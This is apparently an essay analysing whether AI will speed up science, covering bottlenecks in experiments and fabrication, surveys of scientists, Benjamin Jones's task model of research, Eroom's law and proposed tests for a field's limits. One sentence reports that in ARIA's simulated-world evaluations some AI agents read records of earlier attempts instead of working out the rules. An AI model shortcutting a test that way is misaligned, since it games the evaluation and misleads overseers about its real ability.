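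Experiments and fabrication also fail in different ways. If a material breaks under test, the researchers have learned that it is too weak. If they can't make it at all, the hypothesis remains untested, and they still don't know whether the material would have been strong enough. Fabrication experts may be able to judge whether another attempt is worthwhile, but that is a different skill from predicting strength.

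A shortage of specimens can also change the experiment. Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, looked for drugs against a form of macular degeneration, a disease that destroys sight. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay points out that Robin proposed testing the drugs on cells taken directly from the eye, with the natural debris that those cells clear away. The laboratory used a standard cell line and beads instead, because they were quicker to get. This made the test faster but less like a real eye.

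Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that worked on both delays. In 2026 it announced that it could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Of the six parts of its system, two are computational, two make the compound and check its quality, and two test it in cells and in mice. The company also got its animal protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the laboratory, not the AI. That is a fair account of the 24 hours, but they cover only one round, and how many rounds the company needs will depend largely on how good its designs are.

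### What scientists reported in 2026

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, provides the most direct evidence on where scientists now feel held up. The team surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, classified a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, and compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half the scientists used AI daily. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

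About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, among the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output and 46% spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five hours.

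These answers support the view that physical work is becoming the limit, but less strongly than the headline figures suggest. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an article based on an interview with Codreanu, reports that only about a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, though the share was closer to a third in engineering and the physical sciences. Many of the scientists whose bottleneck had moved must therefore have meant some other late stage. The category also combines making a specimen with measuring it, so the answers don't show whether a field is limited by fabrication or by experiments.

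The study recruited scientists through online panels, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may be overrepresented. They are probably more likely than their colleagues to have a backlog of AI-generated ideas, so the 41% may be too high for scientists in general. The study also did not examine whether the ideas in the backlog were good. Codreanu told Gamble that many seemed worth considering, but a scientist can quickly lengthen a list of hypotheses by asking a chatbot for more. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which suggests that some of the new ideas are not very ambitious.

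A survey of this kind can show what scientists do with AI and where they feel delayed, but not which input would speed up their results most, because that depends on what would happen if they had more of each. Finding out would require comparing, for example, laboratories that received extra instrument time with similar ones that received better AI. A bottleneck can also move to a later step while the whole process gets faster. If analysis falls from six months to one and an experiment still takes four, the experiment becomes the longest step, but the project takes five months instead of ten.

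Surveys by other AI companies give mixed results. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary by PyTorchKR (2026), the company also surveyed 528 researchers, who rated generating ideas and collecting data as the most important parts of their work. They mostly used Claude for other tasks, such as analysis and writing, and hardly at all for physical ones. So these researchers did not regard ideas as a solved problem. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents were scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were likely to be optimistic.

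### Understanding and institutions

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Could AI slow science?* that science is shorter of understanding than of ideas or experiments. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures available, stayed constant or slowed. For example, about 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel prizes in 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. This may mean that major discoveries have become rarer, or only that committees take longer to recognise them.

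Kapoor and Narayanan think that scientific progress is slow partly because so many papers are published. Scientists can read only so much, so when more papers appear they rely on the famous ones, and new ideas go unnoticed. Universities also reward people for publishing often, which discourages risky work. On this account, using AI to produce papers faster would not speed up progress, because the production of papers is not the bottleneck.

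They also worry that researchers can use AI tools without understanding them well enough to spot mistakes. Machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields before generative AI arrived. Their other worry is that accurate predictions can lead researchers to keep a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to their orbits. The Sun-centred model was no more accurate at first, but it was much simpler.

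The best reply is that reading, checking and explaining are also kinds of thinking. If the limited attention of human readers is what slows progress, AI that reads papers and finds their mistakes could speed it up. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such tools could help if journals and funders reward people for using them. Understanding can also follow quickly once a result exists, as when researchers simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. Astronomers in the age of epicycles lacked a better idea, so their example suggests that good explanations are scarce, not that ideas are plentiful.

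Blekhman emphasises institutional limits. Getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months, and peer review and legal agreements between universities add delays. He calculates that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens it by less than 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 5% is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the time saved when a better hypothesis makes experiments unnecessary. Laboratories also work on existing grants while they wait for new ones, so a faster grant decision doesn't always produce a faster result.

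These delays come from rules and habits that people can change, unlike the time a cell takes to grow. Capable avoided one of them by getting its protocols approved in advance. Blekhman himself expects large gains from AI once institutions adapt. He compares AI to computers, which were everywhere by 1987 but did not raise measured productivity until the late 1990s, because companies first had to reorganise their work around them. He wants funders to decide on grants within four weeks and journals to publish within two, which would help scientists even if AI improved no further.

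## The view that the slowest tasks decide: economic models of research

Blekhman estimated that much faster reading would shorten a project by less than 5%. His calculation treats the project as a list of steps, some of which AI speeds up. Economists have turned the same idea into models that also cover how good the machines are and what a laboratory does with the money it saves. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models how much faster a field would progress per dollar if machines did more of its work, or did their present work better.

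### Research as a set of tasks

Jones divides research into tasks, such as framing a question, running an assay or writing up results. People can do all of the tasks and machines can do some. "Machines" here means AI, but also telescopes, centrifuges and other equipment. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets at least as much done per dollar as a person would. The work on all the tasks then combines into a rate of progress:

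Ż = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

- Z is the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival with a certain cancer, and Ż is how fast it improves.
- r is the amount of work that a laboratory gets done on a task. It equals the quantity of machinery or labour multiplied by its productivity.
- θ (theta) sets how strongly the weakest tasks drag down the whole.
- φ (phi) makes progress easier or harder as Z rises, and ζ (zeta) is a constant.

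Two more quantities describe the machines: γ (gamma) is the share of tasks they perform, and M is their average productivity at those tasks.

θ determines which kind of average the formula takes. Suppose r is 1 for half the tasks and 9 for the other half. If θ is 1, the result is the ordinary average, 5. If θ is close to 0, the result is close to the geometric mean, 3. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, 1.8, and as θ falls further the result approaches the lowest value, 1. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones pointed out that the harmonic mean of one and infinity is only two. He summarized this as "Bottlenecks kill infinities." A rocket with 98% of its parts may not fly, whereas a student who gets 98% of an exam right has done very well, because exams use the ordinary average.

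Economists usually express the same property as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, the elasticity is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its machine work relative to its human work when machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work. It equals 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 means an elasticity of 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements. As machine work gets cheaper, its share of the budget falls, and no amount of it can make up for a fixed supply of human work. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

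### The limit for perfect machines

About two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes on labour, so Jones often takes the machines' share to be one-third. Suppose machines do half of a laboratory's tasks, at a quarter of what people would cost for the same amount of work. If θ is −1, the laboratory progresses fastest by spending on each task in proportion to the square root of its unit cost. It therefore spends half as much on each machine task as on each human task, and a third of its budget goes on machines.

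Now suppose that the machines become infinitely productive. The most that progress can speed up is

limit = (1 / share of spending on the remaining tasks)^(1 − 1/θ)

The remaining tasks took two-thirds of the spending, and if θ is −1 the exponent is 2. The limit is therefore 1.5 squared, or 2.25. Most of this gain comes from the first tenfold improvement in the machines' productivity, which gives a speedup of about 1.7. A hundredfold improvement gives about 2.0.

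Jones points out that much of the one-third of the research budget spent on machines goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, and those take half of the machine spending, five-sixths of the budget still goes on tasks that have not improved. The limit on the speedup then falls to 1.2 squared, or 1.44. That would still be a large gain. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, a speedup of about 1.44, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as people today.

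### Why Amdahl's law gives a smaller number

For the same one-third share, Amdahl's law gives a limit of only 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5, because it doesn't account for reusing the money that automation frees. At the laboratory in the example, a 30-month project would have 10 months of machine tasks and 20 months of human tasks. Perfect machines cut the project to 20 months, which is Amdahl's speedup of 1.5. They also cost nothing to run, which frees a third of the budget. If the laboratory spends that money on the human tasks, their budget rises from two-thirds of the total to all of it, which pays for 50% more people. The 20 months of work then take 13.3 months, making the project 2.25 times as fast as it was originally.

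The extra factor of 1.5 applies only if money can speed up the slow tasks. It can if the delay comes from a shortage of technicians, but not if researchers are waiting for mice to grow old. When money can't help, the time to a single result falls only by the factor of 1.5 given by Amdahl's law.

Rising prices can also reduce the gain. Jones assumes that wages and equipment costs are fixed because research is only about 3% of the economy. This is reasonable for office space or electricity, but skilled technicians and specialised instruments mostly serve research. If every laboratory spent its savings on them at once, their prices would rise or the queues for them would lengthen.

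### Taking over human tasks

The limits rise much further if AI also takes over work that people now do. The table shows the result for θ = −1, assuming that AI does this work perfectly and for free.

| What machines do perfectly | Share of old spending that remains | Limit with spending on slow tasks unchanged (Amdahl) | Limit with freed money moved to slow tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
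| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 |

The figures of 4 and 225 are very optimistic, because they assume that telescopes, centrifuges and buildings become infinitely productive along with the software. If half of machine spending goes on physical equipment that doesn't improve, that equipment accounts for a sixth of the old budget. Automating 25% of the human tasks then gives at most 2.25 instead of 4, and automating 90% gives about 18 instead of 225. Even if AI took over every human task, the limit would be 36.

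The share of tasks AI takes over matters more than how well it does them. Jones asks what would speed up progress tenfold, a threshold some economists use for "transformative" AI. If θ is −1 and machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending, AI has to take over at least about half of the tasks humans still do, however good it is. If it takes over 60% of them, machines need to be about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it takes over 80%, a tenfold improvement is enough.

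This challenges Amodei's forecast that millions of very intelligent AI systems would speed up biology roughly tenfold. On Jones's assumptions, the systems could not produce that speedup if more than half of the human research tasks had to be done away from a computer. Amodei can reply that the AI systems he describes would direct laboratory work as well as think about it, but then his forecast depends on how much of that work they can take over.

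Taking over more tasks doesn't help much if the machines are mediocre. If machines with today's cost advantage took over all the human tasks in the example, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25, the same as with perfect machines that took over none of those tasks. If the machines were only just worth using, full automation would bring no gain.

All these figures describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. If a field gets harder as it advances, later gains are smaller. Jones cites evidence that this has happened in the economy as a whole and in the long effort to fit more transistors on a chip.

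### Where the value of θ comes from

The value of −1 comes from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, which Jones published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and estimated θ from how a team's results depend on its members. According to Jones, θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. In such a field, a team's results are closer to the level of its weaker members than an ordinary average would be.

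But the tasks in a project may be harder to replace than the members of a team. A good statistician can redo a colleague's poor analysis, while nobody can stand in for a missing microscope. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. If weaker researchers tend to join less ambitious projects, they will seem to drag down their teams more than they really do. Jones acknowledges that the study varied people instead of machines, and argues that the same principles apply. That may well be right, but the estimate itself may not carry over to machines.

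He also points out that a computer can invert the matrix for one large regression in a minute, while doing it by hand would take an economist a lifetime. Yet economists don't seem to be learning about the economy anywhere near that much faster. Jones noted in his talk that the computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while overall productivity in the economy has roughly tripled. If θ were zero or higher, improvements on that scale should have had far larger effects. These examples are good evidence that θ is negative, but they can't show whether it is −0.5 or −2, because nobody has a precise measure of progress in economics.

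The difference greatly affects forecasts. The table below shows the model's results for three values of θ, with machines again starting at one-third of spending.

| θ | Elasticity of substitution | Speedup from machines that are 10% better | Limit for perfect machines | Limit if they also take over 90% of human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 3.4 | 3,375 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 2.25 | 225 |
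| −2 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 1.8 | 58 |

For a small improvement, the speedup depends almost entirely on the machines' share of spending, so it is nearly the same in all three rows. Researchers would therefore learn practically nothing about θ from a 10% improvement in their machines. For perfect machines confined to their present tasks, the limit is between about 2 and 3.5, a range narrow enough to be useful. Once AI takes over most human work, the limits differ by a factor of nearly 60. A θ of about −1 can therefore support a forecast that a narrow AI tool will have modest effects, but not a numerical forecast for AI that does nearly everything.

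### Measuring a field

Jones wants researchers to replace such general values with measurements for each field. They would first choose an outcome and list the tasks that lead to it. The choice of outcome matters because AlphaFold does most of the work of finding a protein's shape, but only a small part of the work of developing a cancer drug. For each task, researchers would then compare how much AI and people get done per dollar. The tasks that AI does reliably and more cheaply give γ, and AI's average advantage on those tasks, weighted according to θ, gives the machines' cost advantage. To estimate θ itself, researchers would vary the effort put into different tasks and see how the outcome changes.

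His example is PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Its designers split the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks and recorded how long AI systems and people took and how often they succeeded. The best AI system at the time succeeded at 21% of the tasks, which would put γ for this kind of work at no more than about 0.2 with that system.

Replication is an unusually easy case because the paper already exists, so the designers know which steps lead to the result. Researchers starting a new project have to find out. Counting tasks also treats a five-minute plot and a week of debugging as equal unless the tasks are weighted. Varying the inputs in a wet laboratory would be expensive, because some groups would have to get several times as much instrument time as others. It would still be worth doing in a few fields, because only large changes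 in the inputs reveal θ.

### The saturation model

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu reach a similar conclusion about the economy as a whole in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), a Brookings Institution working paper. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers everything that people or machines can do virtually, and a physical sector, which covers whatever needs a body, a machine or a place. The physical sector includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual work.

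The outputs of the two sectors combine through the same type of formula as Jones's. If they are complements, intelligence saturates, meaning that each addition raises output by less and total output approaches a ceiling. Even a perfect operator can't make an excavator dig faster than its motor allows. If both sectors had equal weight and the elasticity were 0.5, unlimited intelligence could at most double what the economy produced when the two sectors were equal in size.

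Kording and Marinescu add that more computing may bring less than proportionally more intelligence. For example, if intelligence grew with the square root of computing, a laboratory would need 100 times the computing for ten times the intelligence, and would then still face the physical ceiling.

They focus on the ceiling because AI and the physical sector develop at such different speeds. The price of a given AI task halves about every six months, so it falls to a fifth in about 14 months. A similar fall in the average price of an industrial robot took 30 years, from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. A forecaster can therefore treat AI as nearly unlimited and the physical sector as nearly fixed, at least for a few years.

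Their evidence that returns to intelligence have saturated in the past is less convincing. Research productivity has fallen for decades even as the number of researchers has grown and their computers have improved, but this could mean that the remaining problems are harder. They also cite a study of gifted children that rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQ scores were too low, but this may reflect the limits of IQ tests more than the value of intelligence. Surveys from 2024 found that generative AI saved about 1.4% of working time across the American workforce, but those workers were mostly using chatbots, not the agents of 2026.

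Kording and Marinescu also borrow the elasticity in their main scenario from an estimate of how well machinery and labour replace each other in manufacturing, which may not apply to thinking and physical work. If the two sectors are substitutes instead, output can grow without limit as AI improves. Kording and Marinescu suggest that this parameter explains much of the disagreement between economists and AI experts. They also allow that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise the elasticity. In research, this happens when scientists replace an experiment with a reliable simulation.

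*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), a chapter with the same title as the Google survey, cites two estimates of how much automation could raise economic output. Chad Jones calculated that output would rise by only 50% if machines did all cognitive labour, worth about a third of GDP, infinitely well. This is the same factor of 1.5 that Amdahl's law gives. In a more detailed model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, automation raises output by just 4% after 20 years and 19% after 40.

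Both approaches leave out distinctions that matter in a laboratory. The saturation model combines making a specimen and measuring it in one physical sector, so it can't be used to determine whether fabrication or experiments limit a field. Benjamin Jones's list of tasks could separate the two if someone measured the tasks.

### Better choices of what to test

The most important objection to these models, which also applies to Amdahl's law, is that they treat the way tasks combine to produce a result as fixed. In Jones's model, an AI system can do more thinking or do it more cheaply, but this doesn't change how much a given experiment contributes.

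Agrawal, McHale and Oettl model science as a search through huge numbers of possible questions, ideas, designs and tests, and AI as a tool that improves the search. In their model, the productivity of science is the product of the productivities of these four stages, so if AI makes one stage ten times as productive, science as a whole becomes ten times as productive. If the four stages were instead tasks of equal cost in Jones's model, with a θ of −1, the same improvement would speed up science by a factor of only about 1.5.

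Multiplying makes sense for the choice of experiments, because a tenfold rise in the hit rate brings ten times as many successes from the same number of tests. Jones's model can include this effect only if its user counts better choices as an improvement in the experiments themselves. For example, the limit with perfect machines was 2.25. If the remaining work consists entirely of running trials, and the machines also choose trials well enough to halve the number needed for each result, the remaining work per result halves and the limit doubles to 4.5.

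The gain from choosing better candidates is also limited, because a hit rate can't exceed 100%. A laboratory that already succeeds with one candidate in four can improve by at most a factor of four, while one that succeeds with one in 1,000 could improve far more, provided that existing knowledge is good enough to pick out the right candidates. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl doubt that it always is. They expect human judgement to remain important for about a decade, especially where data are sparse, and they warn that a bottleneck in any of the four stages can hold back the whole process.

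### When the changes are large

It is also risky to apply values of θ that fit past research to a much larger change. θ is a single number in the model, but the ease of replacing one input with another can change suddenly. Engineers who don't trust a simulation use it to shorten a list of candidates, then test everything left on the list. Once they trust it, they may stop testing altogether. Thinking and experiments then go from complements to substitutes, a change that no one could have predicted from the earlier data.

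New tools also change the list of tasks. Economists with statistical software run regressions that nobody would have attempted by hand, and then have to check and interpret them. Jones cites a comment by the economist Bronwyn Hall that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics while people continued to do a large share of the important work, partly because new tools can create new tasks for people. AI could also create such tasks, which would keep γ lower than we would expect from today's list.

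Substitution may also become harder as AI takes over more work. Researchers will replace the easiest experiments first, and the rest will include trials that regulators require and measurements of things nobody has seen before. If nothing can replace those, θ falls towards minus infinity and the exponent in the formula for the limit falls to 1. The limit is then the same as Amdahl's, even if the laboratory moves every dollar it saves to the slow tasks.

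## Seven tests for finding what limits a field

The existing estimates of θ come from teams of people, not machines, so they can't settle how easily thought replaces experiments in a particular laboratory. A forecaster has to examine the field itself. The views described so far differ on three points that evidence could help decide.

Amodei and Kelly disagree mainly about whether thought can replace trials. Both accept that cells grow at their own pace, but Amodei expects a better thinker to need far fewer experiments on them. People who agree about how far thought can replace trials can still disagree about whether trials can run in parallel and whether capacity can expand. Jones's higher limits assume that capacity can expand, but money can't quickly buy another collider or more patients with a rare disease.

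Seven tests are relevant to these disagreements. They draw on ideas from economics, drug discovery and the history of science, but this combination is new and not an established method. Each test requires specifying an outcome and a stage of work.

### Time accounting

A laboratory can start by recording when, in a few typical rounds, its researchers settled on a design, ordered the specimen, received it, finished measuring it, and settled on the next design. In an insight-limited field, most of the time passes between finishing the measurement and settling on the next design. In an experiment-limited field, it passes between receiving the specimen and finishing the measurement, including any wait for an instrument. In a fabrication-limited field, it passes between ordering the specimen and receiving it.

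Suppose a superconducting chip spends six weeks in the foundry, two days cooling and one day in calibration, followed by a week of measurement and two weeks of analysis. The round takes 66 days, and fabrication accounts for 64% of that time.

The record also needs an entry for permission. Jones lists the steps of an economics project that uses American census data. The economist has to get the Census Bureau's approval, work in a secure data centre and go through a disclosure review before publishing. Nobody makes or measures anything during these waits, so a record without a permission entry would probably count them as thinking.

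Like Amdahl's law, time accounting doesn't count the rounds that better thinking could save. Even if fabrication takes up 64% of each round, the field is insight-limited if knowing where the energy goes would have made most of the chips unnecessary. The record should also count only work that delays the next step, since a designer who draws the next chip while the current one spends six weeks in the foundry doesn't lengthen the round.

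### Backlog

Work queues up for whatever is scarce, so a laboratory can look for its limit by counting the designs that are ready to make, the finished specimens that nobody has measured and the hours its instruments stand idle. In an experiment-limited field, many specimens are waiting to be measured. In a fabrication-limited field, many designs are waiting to be made, and the instruments have time to spare. In an insight-limited field, the workshop and the instruments both have time to spare, or researchers fill it with trials from which they expect little.

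The average wait in a steady queue, in months, is the number of items in the queue divided by the number completed each month. If 30 designs are waiting for a workshop that finishes five a month, a new design will wait about six months.

The main weakness of this test, as with the backlogs that scientists reported to Google, is that adding an idea to a list takes almost no effort. A laboratory can check its own backlog by testing the top designs and a few chosen at random from the whole queue. If both groups often succeed, the laboratory is short of capacity. If only the top designs succeed, the ranking works and testing the rest would add little. If hardly any succeed, the laboratory is short of good ideas, however long its queue is.

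Prices also affect queues. A shared instrument that is free to use can attract a long queue of unimportant work, and a useful instrument may sit idle because nobody has the money to pay an operator.

### Past cheapening

When one input becomes much cheaper, the change is close to an experiment on the whole field. Progress should speed up if that input was the main limit, and if it doesn't, something else was probably holding the field back more. Jones proposes a similar test: did progress speed up dramatically after machines became vastly better at an important task? Microscopes, telescopes and spectrometers far surpass the human senses, but he thinks other bottlenecks still limited the fields that use them.

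Drug discovery is the best-documented example. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, collect figures on how much cheaper its inputs became:

- **Making molecules.** During the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold.
- **Screening.** The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s.
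- **Protein structures.** Working out a structure by X-ray crystallography took at least 1,000 times fewer hours of labour than 50 years earlier.
- **DNA sequencing.** It became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s.

Yet the cost of each approved drug kept doubling about every nine years, rising nearly 100-fold after inflation between 1950 and 2010. Jack Scannell named this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. In 2025 the cost was still about 100 times its 1950 level, according to *The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025).

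This is good evidence that making and screening molecules was not the main limit on new drugs. The main limit could have been clinical trials, the choice of targets, the quality of early tests or stricter regulation.

Other conditions changed over those 60 years, and without cheap screening the decline might have been steeper. For example, each successful drug makes the next one less valuable, because a new treatment has to improve on those that doctors already have. Scannell and Bosley call this the "better than the Beatles" problem. The test's result also depends on which outcome is chosen. Cheap sequencing transformed genetics, so geneticists would get a very different answer.

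### Why falling output per researcher doesn't identify the limit

Economists often cite a related statistic from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the rate of progress in several fields with the number of researchers. They found that output per researcher had fallen sharply. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

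Any of the three limits could produce the same fall, not only the shortage of ideas that the title suggests. Suppose a researcher runs ten trials a year and one in ten succeeds. The number of successes a year halves if good ideas run low and only one trial in 20 succeeds. It also halves if each trial takes twice as long, whether the extra time is spent measuring or making the specimen. Many of the extra chip researchers, for example, may have been working on manufacturing.

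In Jones's model, φ represents this growing difficulty. It multiplies the whole formula rather than any one task, so estimating φ can't show which task is scarce. Approvals per dollar would be just as ambiguous if researchers didn't also know which inputs became cheaper.

### Foresight

Some results could have come years earlier from data researchers already had. The foresight test compares the date of a past result with the date when the last piece of evidence it needed became available. If a long time passed between the two, the field was insight-limited in the meantime. If the result quickly followed a new measurement, researchers had probably been waiting for that measurement. If it quickly followed a new way of making a specimen, fabrication had probably held them back.

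Hassabis's proposal is an extreme version of this test, because an AI system would have to derive general relativity from what people knew in 1911, four years before Einstein completed it. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him in February 2026 saying that success would amount to artificial general intelligence. He proposed it as a test of AI, but it also raises the question of whether physicists in 1911 had all the data they needed.

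Physicists apparently already had the data they needed for general relativity, judging by the history in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). The theory describes gravity as a curvature of space and time. Physicists already knew, to about one part in a billion, that bodies of different mass fall at the same rate. They also knew that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's law could not explain, and they blamed an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Einstein began in 1907 with the insight that acceleration mimics gravity. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them, wrongly believing that they did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. That mistake delayed the theory by two years, and a better reasoner could have avoided the delay without any new measurement.

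The theory of gravity was therefore insight-limited in 1911. To confirm the new theory, however, other physicists wanted evidence that starlight bends near the Sun, and astronomers had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to measure the bending.

Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, argued in January 2026 that a language model could derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with the assumptions. Newton's law was so accurate that a system trained to reduce prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. AI solved much harder mathematical problems later that year, but people had already posed those problems, so the results don't show whether AI can find new premises for physics.

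Several groups have tried to build such historical models. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes one that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on data from before 1900. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once produced the idea that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the concept of the photon. But the model failed most of the time, and often only imitated the language of old physics texts.

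We can learn little about the data from such failures, because the model may simply be weak. In another experiment that 张 describes, Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The law could be found from the data, but the model produced a different, wrong one for each system. A success is more informative, as long as the model had no access to later knowledge.

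That is hard to guarantee. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. The model could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws, because the filter had missed some later text. Experimenters can also give away the answer. Hla supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, and choosing it was a large part of the discovery.

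ARIA (2026), the British government's research funding agency, has AI agents work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds through experiments, so they can't rely on remembered physics. Even there, some agents tried to read the records of earlier attempts instead of finding the rules themselves.

A single famous case is also a poor guide to a field. General relativity, for example, is well known partly because Einstein needed so little data. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis expects physics to be among the first sciences AGI transforms. This is plausible where the data already exist, but less so in particle physics, where Amodei sees a shortage of data. A fair test would take, say, the 20 most important results in a field over ten years and date the evidence behind each one.

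### Stand-in quality

This test asks how well a simulation, an assay or an animal experiment predicts the real outcome.

A strong correlation suggests that insight limits the field, because simulations or cheap assays can then replace many real trials. If the correlation is weak, the limit is more likely to be experiments, since researchers learn little until they run the real trial or build a better assay. The test for a fabrication limit is how well researchers can predict whether they will be able to make something, because a simulation may accurately predict a material's strength without showing how to produce it.

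Scannell and Bosley calculate how much this correlation matters in drug discovery. They give each candidate a score on the cheap test, Y, and a real outcome, R. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them, ρ (rho), is the test's predictive validity. Researchers keep the candidates that score at least y, and a candidate is truly good if its real outcome is at least r. The hit rate among those they keep is

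hit rate = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

where P means the probability for a candidate chosen at random. Higher throughput lets researchers set a higher cut-off. A laboratory that screens 1,000 candidates for each one it keeps can take the top one in 1,000, and if it screens 10,000 it can take the top one in 10,000. The table gives the hit rates from this formula when one candidate in 100 is truly good.

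| Correlation with the real outcome | Keep the top 1 in 1,000 | Keep the top 1 in 10,000 | Keep the top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

A laboratory with a correlation of 0.4 and a throughput of 1,000 has a hit rate of 14%. Screening ten times as many candidates raises the hit rate to 21%, while raising the correlation to 0.5 gives 23% with no extra screening. If the correlation starts at 0.1, raising it to 0.2 helps more than even a 100-fold rise in throughput, because picking the highest scores on a nearly meaningless test is not much better than picking at random. With a good test, a 100-fold rise in throughput can be worth more than a gain of 0.1 in correlation.

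Several mediocre tests are also a poor substitute for one good test. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 requires screening 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Three tests in a row, with correlations of 0.6, require screening 70 because they reject many good candidates, and the candidates that pass all three are still worse. A second test can even lower the hit rate if it mostly repeats the first and poorly predicts results in patients.

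This could explain Eroom's law. Scannell and Bosley suggest that when animal and laboratory models predict patients' responses well, they lead to cures, and researchers then no longer need those models. That leaves the diseases with poor models, which faster screening can't make up for. They attribute the small rise in drug approvals from about 2012 to better models for rare diseases and cancers with simple genetic causes, which fits this explanation. But the explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how these correlations changed over 60 years.

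If it is right, early drug discovery is limited by experiments, specifically by their quality rather than their number. Training AI on the same assays doesn't solve this. Scannell argues in Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that an AI system trained on data from poor disease models produces wrong answers faster. Companies may also undervalue better assays. *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (2025) points out that the usual way of valuing a drug programme, by its risk-adjusted expected profits, is insensitive to the quality of the decisions made during the programme.

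The correlation is hard to measure because researchers seldom run the full trial on candidates that failed the cheap test. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 across all candidates, but only the top tenth go on to a full trial. Among those, the correlation will be only about 0.23 because their scores on the cheap test are similar, so the test will look worse than it is. It may also look too good if researchers check it only on familiar kinds of candidate and then use it on new ones.

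### Hit rate

The hit-rate test compares ways of choosing candidates. An AI system and experts each choose a group, and researchers put both groups through the same blinded trial and count the successes. If the AI's choices succeed much more often, better insight was available and the field had lacked it. If no method beats the experts, the missing information probably has to come from new experiments, although a better method might still find it in existing data.

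For fabrication, researchers should record separately how many candidates they could make and how many of those worked. If they choose 100 designs, make 60 and find that 12 work, the hit rate is 12% of the designs chosen but 20% of those made. Choosing designs that are twice as likely to work would give 24 successes. Making all 100 would give 20, if the other 40 were equally good. Reporting only the 12% would hide how much the laboratory could gain from better fabrication.

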